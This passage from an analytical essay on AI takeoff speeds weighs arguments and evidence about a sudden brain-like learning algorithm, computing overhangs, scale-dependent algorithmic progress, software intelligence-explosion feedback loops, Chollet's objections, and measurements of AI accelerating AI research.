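He thinks that once the algorithm does anything that looks like a step toward general intelligence, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of further research. "AI 2027", a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He expects the process to take at most two calendar years, and a single training run might be enough.

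He also thinks the system would need little computing. He estimates that training it would take about 2 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Ten of the chips that AI companies used in 2025, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 23 days at full speed, which is close to his guess of a couple of weeks. After training, a single gaming graphics card could run the system at the speed of human thought.

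Christiano would ask why nobody sells a weaker version first. Byrnes answers that language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written, whereas the new algorithm would have to work things out from experience, as AlphaZero did in learning Go without human games. He expects such a system to be useless for most of its development. Because it also has to compete with language models, he expects it to attract little attention or money until it can do something they can't, and he thinks it will be almost finished by then.

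Byrnes also points to nuclear chain reactions when people object that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Nobody could produce a chain reaction until physicists understood the nucleus, and AI researchers may lack an equally basic piece of understanding. Similarly, researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others provided a fairly simple framework.

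### Greenblatt's reply

These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time. But Greenblatt, in a comment on the post, argued that Byrnes had answered the weaker form of the objection. The stronger form is that, after the discovery, people will have an incomplete version of the algorithm before a complete one, and will probably combine it with language models to get some use out of it. The algorithm will also need enormous computers at first. Greenblatt expects somebody to use a large cluster of chips to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

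He doesn't think a simple core would make development quick, either. Someone could explain the essentials of today's language models in about 30 pages, but getting from the early models to the current ones took many years of research.

Byrnes doubts that the combination would work. Someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand asks what it means. A module that made her repeat the remark in similar situations would probably make her learn less. Greenblatt replied that language models learn from human text in subtler ways than repeating it, since training on random computer code makes them better at many other things. Developers only need to find some way for the new system to benefit from the same text. They would have a strong financial reason to try, so this is probably the weakest part of Byrnes's scenario.

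Another commenter argued that partial copies of the brain should be useful. Evolution can keep a change only if it helps right away, so each part of the brain must have been useful when it first appeared. The reply was that engineers also developed the steam engine in useful stages, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place. People who reverse-engineer the brain might be in the same position, while people who invent a similar algorithm themselves would be more like the original engineers.

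Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about how quickly a system would pass through the human range. Byrnes thinks AlphaZero needed little extra work to go from skilled player to strongly superhuman. Greenblatt estimates that this step would still take 30 to 300 times as much computing. He measures skill in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's abilities vary. A good player is about 2 above the median and a strongly superhuman one about 7.5, a gap of 5.5. In Go, each tenfold increase in computing raised skill by roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations. For AI in general, he expects a gain closer to 1.2 around the level of top humans. If that rate held across the whole gap, the step would take about 38,000 times as much computing.

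### What could be waiting

If the necessary computers already exist, even a factor of 300 may not cause much delay. In 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg examined what would happen if people were slow to discover the software for human-level AI while computers kept getting cheaper. The later they discovered it, the more machines would be ready to run it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this a "computing overhang" in 2012. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* extended the idea to knowledge, since a system that had reached human level without reading the internet could improve quickly by reading it.

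Besides chips, an overhang can therefore consist of data and written knowledge, or of algorithms that people could already run but have not discovered or combined. Byrnes expects the 100,000 papers on the details of the brain to become useful once someone understands the outline. Those papers contain both written knowledge and algorithms of this kind.

An overhang of computing power can't start a jump by itself. It can make one bigger, but only if the new system is already much better than the software it replaces. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which its makers can copy to millions of computers at almost no cost. Little changes, because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. This is a good answer to the argument that AI will jump because it is easy to copy, but it does not rule out Byrnes's scenario, in which the new algorithm is much better.

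AI developers already use much of the world's written knowledge. They trained language models on most of the public internet while the models were still far below human level at most work, and they have kept improving the training data since. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge argues from experience that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data.

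In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes notes that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a program called nanochat matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about a 600th of the price. Byrnes's rough breakdown attributes a factor of 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to software that uses the chips more efficiently. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational pages. Both sets of pages came from the internet, but developers took years to learn how to get more out of it.

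A system that learned as efficiently as people do could still get more from all this text than current models do, though nobody knows how much more.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues against the existence of a large stock of undiscovered algorithms by comparing AI to video games. Whenever a more powerful console came out, programmers needed only a few years to learn nearly everything it could do, and even the cleverest programmer couldn't make a modern game run on a 1970s Atari. By this reasoning, AI researchers should also be close to the limit of their hardware, especially since evolution arrived at similar networks several times.

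The comparison works best for improvements to a known kind of program. Game programmers knew what they wanted to draw and could see at once whether a trick worked. Researchers looking for a new way to learn may not be able to tell whether an idea works until most of the method is in place.

### Five hundred upbringings

A rough calculation shows how large the computing overhang might be. Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a common middle estimate, and that growing up takes 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. A human upbringing then takes about 10^24 operations, and the computation used to train GPT-4 would have been enough for 20 upbringings.

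The largest training runs are now much bigger, though developers seldom publish the figures. Outside estimates for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, were around 5 × 10^26 operations, and some runs in 2026 were probably larger. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations uses as much computation as 500 upbringings. If it took 100 days, the same machines could afterward run about 58,000 minds at human speed, again assuming 10^15 operations a second for each.

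The result depends heavily on the assumptions. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* allows for the difficulty of imitating the brain on ordinary chips and estimates that an upbringing takes between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. At the upper end, the large run would have enough computation for only five upbringings, compared with 25,000 under Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10^22.

| Operations to reach adult level | Number that fit in a run of 5 × 10^26 |
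|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 (Byrnes) | 25,000 |
| 10^24 (middle estimate of the brain's speed) | 500 |
| 10^26 (high estimate) | 5 |

Five hundred upbringings would not necessarily produce a mind 500 times as capable, since 500 people of average ability can't do everything one exceptional person can. But the spare capacity could be used to train one system further. If Greenblatt is right that going from skilled to strongly superhuman takes 30 to 300 times as much computing, a company with a 500-fold reserve could start that run the same week. If it takes 38,000 times as much, the company would run out of computing a little over halfway to strongly superhuman, measured in tenfold increases.

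The calculation is also slight evidence against a large overhang. At 2025 prices, 10^24 operations cost about $700,000, which many companies and some universities could afford. If the right algorithm were easy to find and needed only as much computation as a human upbringing, one of them might already have found it. But such experiments have been affordable for only a few years.

### First versions waste computing

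The calculation assumes that the first system to use the new method would be as efficient as the brain, but new methods rarely start out efficient. Greenblatt guesses that early versions might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime to match top experts. On the assumptions above, that is 10^27 operations, twice as many as the large run used. Developers would then have no spare capacity at first and would have to wait for better software or more chips.

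MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the wait might be short. It estimates the yearly fall in the computing needed to match an existing level of capability. One analysis of the data gives a factor of 60 and another gives 16, while older estimates were close to 3. The author expects about 20 for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

Suppose the first useful version of a new method takes a full run of 5 × 10^26 operations. The table shows how long it would take before the same result needed only as much computation as one human upbringing, and then only as much as Byrnes's figure.

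| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 2 × 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 9.2 years |
| 16 times | 2.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |

Even at the fastest rate, the method would work for well over a year before anyone but the richest companies could use it. Greenblatt expects something close to this. But the yearly gains might not carry over to the new method, because they come from language models, where developers who are catching up can learn from the leader's published methods and often from its models' answers.

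Byrnes would also object to the starting point. He expects researchers to make the method efficient while it is still obscure, because nobody runs a year-long experiment if a few months of programming can shorten it to weeks. This is plausible for a method that gives encouraging results on small computers, since small groups have little computing power to waste. But if the method showed no sign of success without a data center, a small group would have no working version to make more efficient.

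### Gains that grow with scale

Some methods do look unimpressive on small computers. By an earlier estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by training small models with and without the period's main innovations and measuring how much computing each one saved.

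At small scale, all the innovations the researchers tested together reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying their separate savings would give 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped. The researchers also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Transformers needed about 1/8 as much computing as LSTMs to reach an easy target and 1/29 as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 implies a 352-fold saving.

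Until 2022, developers made their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting this mistake produced another gain, which was slight for small models but 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023 models. Everything else contributed only a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two that grow with scale account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically.

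The 352-fold figure is uncertain, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and extrapolating so far beyond that size magnifies small errors in the trend. Researchers have also spent much more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such algorithms as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the future.

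Computers large enough to bring out the transformer's full advantage did not exist in 2017. Companies built them over the following years, so the advantage grew gradually. A similar discovery today could be used on the largest machines immediately, which supports the overhang argument. Suppose a new method reduces the computing needed by a factor of 2 at 10^20 operations, and that factor doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. At 5 × 10^26 operations, the factor would be about 200.

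Developers probably wouldn't risk their largest run on a method that had saved only a factor of 2. They would first try it at several intermediate sizes, which might take months, and the later trials would produce models worth using. The method might also run poorly on existing chips, as LSTMs do because reading one token at a time leaves much of a modern chip idle.

This kind of method is also less open to the objection that somebody would already have found it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could even do worse than existing ones in small experiments and better in large ones, which few people can afford to run. But Byrnes can't give this reply, because he expects his algorithm to work on ten chips.

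Byrnes does find some support in the study, though he calls it weak evidence. He reads it as showing that, apart from the transformer itself and the 2022 correction, years of work have made language models' learning algorithm perhaps only ten times more efficient. If researchers usually get close to a method's limit soon after they start using it, a new method should improve quickly too. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that he had left out later forms of training, especially reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That training made advanced mathematics and programming possible, and it lets a small model match a much larger one without it. If it counts, researchers were still finding large gains many years after the transformer appeared.

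### How reasoning models used what was there

The reasoning models of 2024 are a recent example of a new method being applied to unused capacity. Developers already had language models that could reason somewhat when prompted, large data centers, and many mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. They used these resources and reinforcement learning to train models that reasoned much better.

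Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth. That is a big step for one change of method, but far less than ten years of growth.

Much of the benefit also came later. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, reasoning models started only slightly above the old trend, then pulled away as progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four measures it examined, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

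So developers used this overhang gradually. They had to make suitable problems, learn how to keep longer training runs stable, and free up chips they were already using to train other models and answer customers' questions.

There is now less unused capacity of this kind, since models already use extra computing to produce better answers by reasoning for longer. A new method would have to beat a language model that can think for hours, which makes the possible jump smaller. A weak early version could also more easily go unnoticed next to such a model, as Byrnes expects.

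Reasoning models were an easy case for the gradual view, however. The companies that developed them already owned the data centers and were improving models that had millions of users, so each partial success was worth selling. A group with a very different algorithm might have no product until late in its work, and if ten chips were enough to train the system, the group would not need to persuade a large company to lend it a data center.

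## Would better learning set off a feedback loop in AI research?

A group that trained a much better learner on ten chips could use it for AI research, including work on improving the learner itself. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". This loop is part of step 5 of the jump argument.

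The loop doesn't need new hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) hold the number of chips fixed and let only the software improve. They count nearly everything except the chips as software, including network designs, training methods, data and the programs around a model. Once AI systems can do all the work of a human research staff, companies could run many times more of them than there are leading human researchers. Better software then makes these AI researchers cheaper to run or more capable, and they improve the software faster.

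### Does each improvement come sooner than the last?

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which works against the loop. Eth and Davidson express the balance as a number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles when the total research effort since the field began doubles once.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Whenever software quality doubles, the same chips do twice as much research per month. But each new doubling of quality requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Since the work grows by that factor while the speed doubles, each doubling takes

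2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes three months, the results look like this:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as good. With r above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which can't happen, because every program has some limit to its efficiency. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden therefore treat the distance to those limits as a separate quantity, along with r and the initial speed-up from automation.

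### A higher curve or a different shape

People discussing a breakthrough can easily confuse the initial speed-up with r. Suppose people still do the research, effort triples every year as companies hire staff and buy chips, and r is 1, so software quality also triples every year. Then a discovery makes every researcher ten times as productive overnight. A year later, software is seven times as good as it would have been otherwise. The lead approaches a factor of ten and stays there, because researchers use up the easy improvements sooner and growth settles back to a tripling a year. The discovery has produced a one-time gain of about 2.1 years of progress. A ten-year gain would require a discovery that made researchers 59,000 times as productive.

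If AI already does all the research, a tenfold gain makes every doubling ten times shorter but doesn't change the ratio between one doubling time and the next. With r at 0.7, the first doubling would take nine days instead of three months. Eight doublings, a 256-fold improvement, would take about eight and a half months, and the ninth would again take about three months. The same improvement would take five years at a tripling a year, so even a loop that is slowing down can produce large gains before it fades.

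A breakthrough would change the shape of the curve if it raised r. A new kind of learning algorithm might do so for a while, since nobody would have found its easy improvements yet. A breakthrough could also change the curve by removing a human bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, research can get at most ten times faster while people do a tenth of the work, and the loop stalls at that limit whatever the value of r. An AI that could take over the last tenth would remove the limit, even if it were only slightly more capable than its predecessor. Forming new concepts may well be among the last things researchers have to do themselves, so removing this bottleneck is probably the most important way fluid abstraction could affect the loop.

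A new method can raise both the level of AI capabilities and their rate of improvement without a feedback loop, as Epoch AI found with reasoning models. A feedback loop would make the rate of improvement keep increasing.

### What is r today?

Nobody has run AI research without people, so estimates of r come from history. When progress is steady, r equals the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that research effort has roughly tripled every year, and they collect estimates of software progress, which differ widely.

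| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, frontier-sized models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for r, the dividing line between a feedback loop that speeds up and one that runs down. Eth and Davidson had concluded a year and a half earlier that r was probably above 1. There is so much disagreement about the inputs that neither result rules out either outcome.

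These calculations also assume that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, better software adds less to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or chips. They estimate from engineers' reports that the gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. By their figures, tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. That would roughly triple research effort at the 15% threshold, just enough to keep up with the rising difficulty of research, but would not quite double it at 9%. They think the effect is growing and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

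### Experiments need chips

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and the argument holds the number of chips fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments used the rest.

If researchers and experiments matter equally, so that output is the square root of their product, a hundred times as many AI researchers would produce only ten times as much progress with the same number of experiments. In the loop, doubling software quality would make research 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. At an r of 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last.

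Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing needed to run a leading image-recognition system at a given standard fell by a factor of 18. If every doubling of software quality also doubles the number of experiments the same chips can run, the dividing line returns to 1. Reducing the computing needed for training would also shorten another delay, the months it takes to train each new generation of AI.

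This reply works for experiments that stay the same size. It doesn't help much with ideas whose benefits show up only in the largest training runs. Most of the past gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Researchers have tried to estimate how far extra labor can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

Even if a feedback loop starts, it may soon stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of research much more than others. If two stages of training cost the same and AI makes one free, the total cost only halves, and further progress depends on the other stage.

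### Chollet's case against an explosion

In his 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", Chollet objected to the idea that a machine could increase its intelligence by itself. In the summary that Crivello quotes, he called intelligence "situational". In his view, a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive more than a few days on the sea floor. He argued that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilization, so a better brain would soon run into the limits of its surroundings.

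He also argued that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Science is one example, since scientists use earlier discoveries to make new ones. The resources they receive have grown exponentially, yet he judged that science advances at a roughly linear pace. When one part of a system improves, something else holds the system back. In science, later discoveries are harder to make, and larger groups of researchers spend more of their time coordinating. As Mind Matters (2018) summarized his view, intelligence will keep increasing with civilization and AI, but linearly.

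Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a superpower. Yudkowsky replied that human intelligence is like a superpower from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the world of 2017 would have looked like magic to people in 1517. The second example helps Chollet at least as much, since people's brains hardly changed in those 500 years, while the knowledge and equipment around them did.

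Other critics attacked Chollet's use of the No Free Lunch theorem. Under this theorem, no method beats blind search on average across all possible problems, which Chollet took as support for his claim that no intelligence is truly general. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theorem is a trivial statement about random problems. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* adds that our universe isn't random, so a machine could outthink people in it without being able to solve every conceivable problem. These critics seem to be right, but Chollet's argument about bottlenecks doesn't need the theorem.

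His claim that science progresses linearly is harder to assess, because it depends on how progress is measured. Before AI did much of the research, the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about three each year, which is exponential progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same kind of progress appears as a steady gain in points each year. Progress could therefore look linear to someone who judged science by the usefulness of its results, even if it looked exponential to someone who measured efficiency.

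The argument about surroundings is strong for medicine or farming, where practical delays limit what a quick learner can do. It is weaker for AI research, which happens mostly on computers and often gives results within hours. The main external limit there is the supply of chips, so Chollet's general objection is largely the same as the question about experiments. His remark in September 2026 that progress had been faster than he predicted is compatible with the essay, because progress can be faster than expected and still be linear.

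### A test of research judgment

If experiments are the bottleneck, choosing them well helps as much as buying more chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight unpublished research tasks, such as selecting training data and aligning models against hostile prompts. The model under test chooses the experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same in every trial, writes the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single chip.

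The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about their field and then worked with the same coding model and limits. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40, its efficiency is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. Efficiency among leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. At the newer pace, efficiency would improve tenfold in ten months.

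The final scores show no such change, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout, relative to a weak starting solution. Both results can be right because most attempts improve quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of the final score halfway through. A model that stays about 5% ahead will match that final score in half the time, so a small advantage in quality becomes a twofold advantage in computing. The saving in computing is the relevant measure for the feedback loop, but it doesn't mean the models' best work improved abruptly.

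The results fit a change in the rate of progress better than a single jump. Two straight trend lines on a logarithmic scale, one before December 2025 and one after, account for 96% of the variation between models. Models also became better at predicting experimental results, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that a gradual curve fits this improvement well.

Fluid abstraction doesn't seem to have caused the gains. The researchers classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined published methods, and some changed the structure of a method. None contained a newly invented component, and a search of about 1,600 experiments from the best attempts found none. The experts didn't invent any either, and they combined published methods 72% of the time, so these tasks evidently reward good recombination. The timing also suggests this, because the faster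 trend began three months before the best commercial model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3.

The tasks also leave out some of the hardest parts of research. Every task came with a clear score, and hiding it on four of them roughly halved the efficiency of the two models tested, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The models didn't have to choose which problems were worth solving, either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

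Jaffe and Sherburn calculated from their trend that if AI ran an entire laboratory, progress would sustain itself across most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider. If a third of the research budget still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. This human bottleneck makes the last part of the job that AI can't do unusually important. The calculation assumes that the untested parts of research judgment improve as fast as the tested ones.

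### How much faster is one company?

METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

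The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to its earlier trend in 2026, but the index covers only released models, so it would miss a recent acceleration inside a company.

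If overall progress has doubled, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress also comes from growing training compute, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Better software in turn depends on experiments as well as research labor. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She estimates roughly ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

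More direct evidence is consistent with a large effect but doesn't establish one of that size. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

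Cotra's argument also implies that one year of faster progress isn't enough to tell whether progress will then slow down, hold its new pace or keep accelerating. A one-off gain in productivity would speed up progress until the growing difficulty of research slowed it down again. Without extra chips, AI's contribution would have to keep growing to maintain the new pace, and grow faster still to increase it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, but much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a feedback loop could run on such tasks alone, improving AI's ability to optimize software much faster than its usefulness elsewhere.

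The AI Futures Project drew a stronger conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8, or 80% of one doubling). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Extending the recent improvement in research judgment, with no further acceleration, puts its arrival before the end of that year.

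These forecasts extend trends in existing systems, and none includes the discovery of a missing ingredient. Eth and Davidson likewise say that the explosion they describe needs only ordinary improvements that feed back into research, not a discontinuous jump. But Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if continuing the trend comes to require new ideas, which they found in none of the submissions they classified. The missing ingredient could matter then, because a system that could form new concepts might keep the loop going.

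Faster research could also come first and lead to the ingredient. The discovery would then be a smaller discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, because progress would already be faster before it. A gain equal to ten years of progress at the old pace is equal to only five years at twice that pace.
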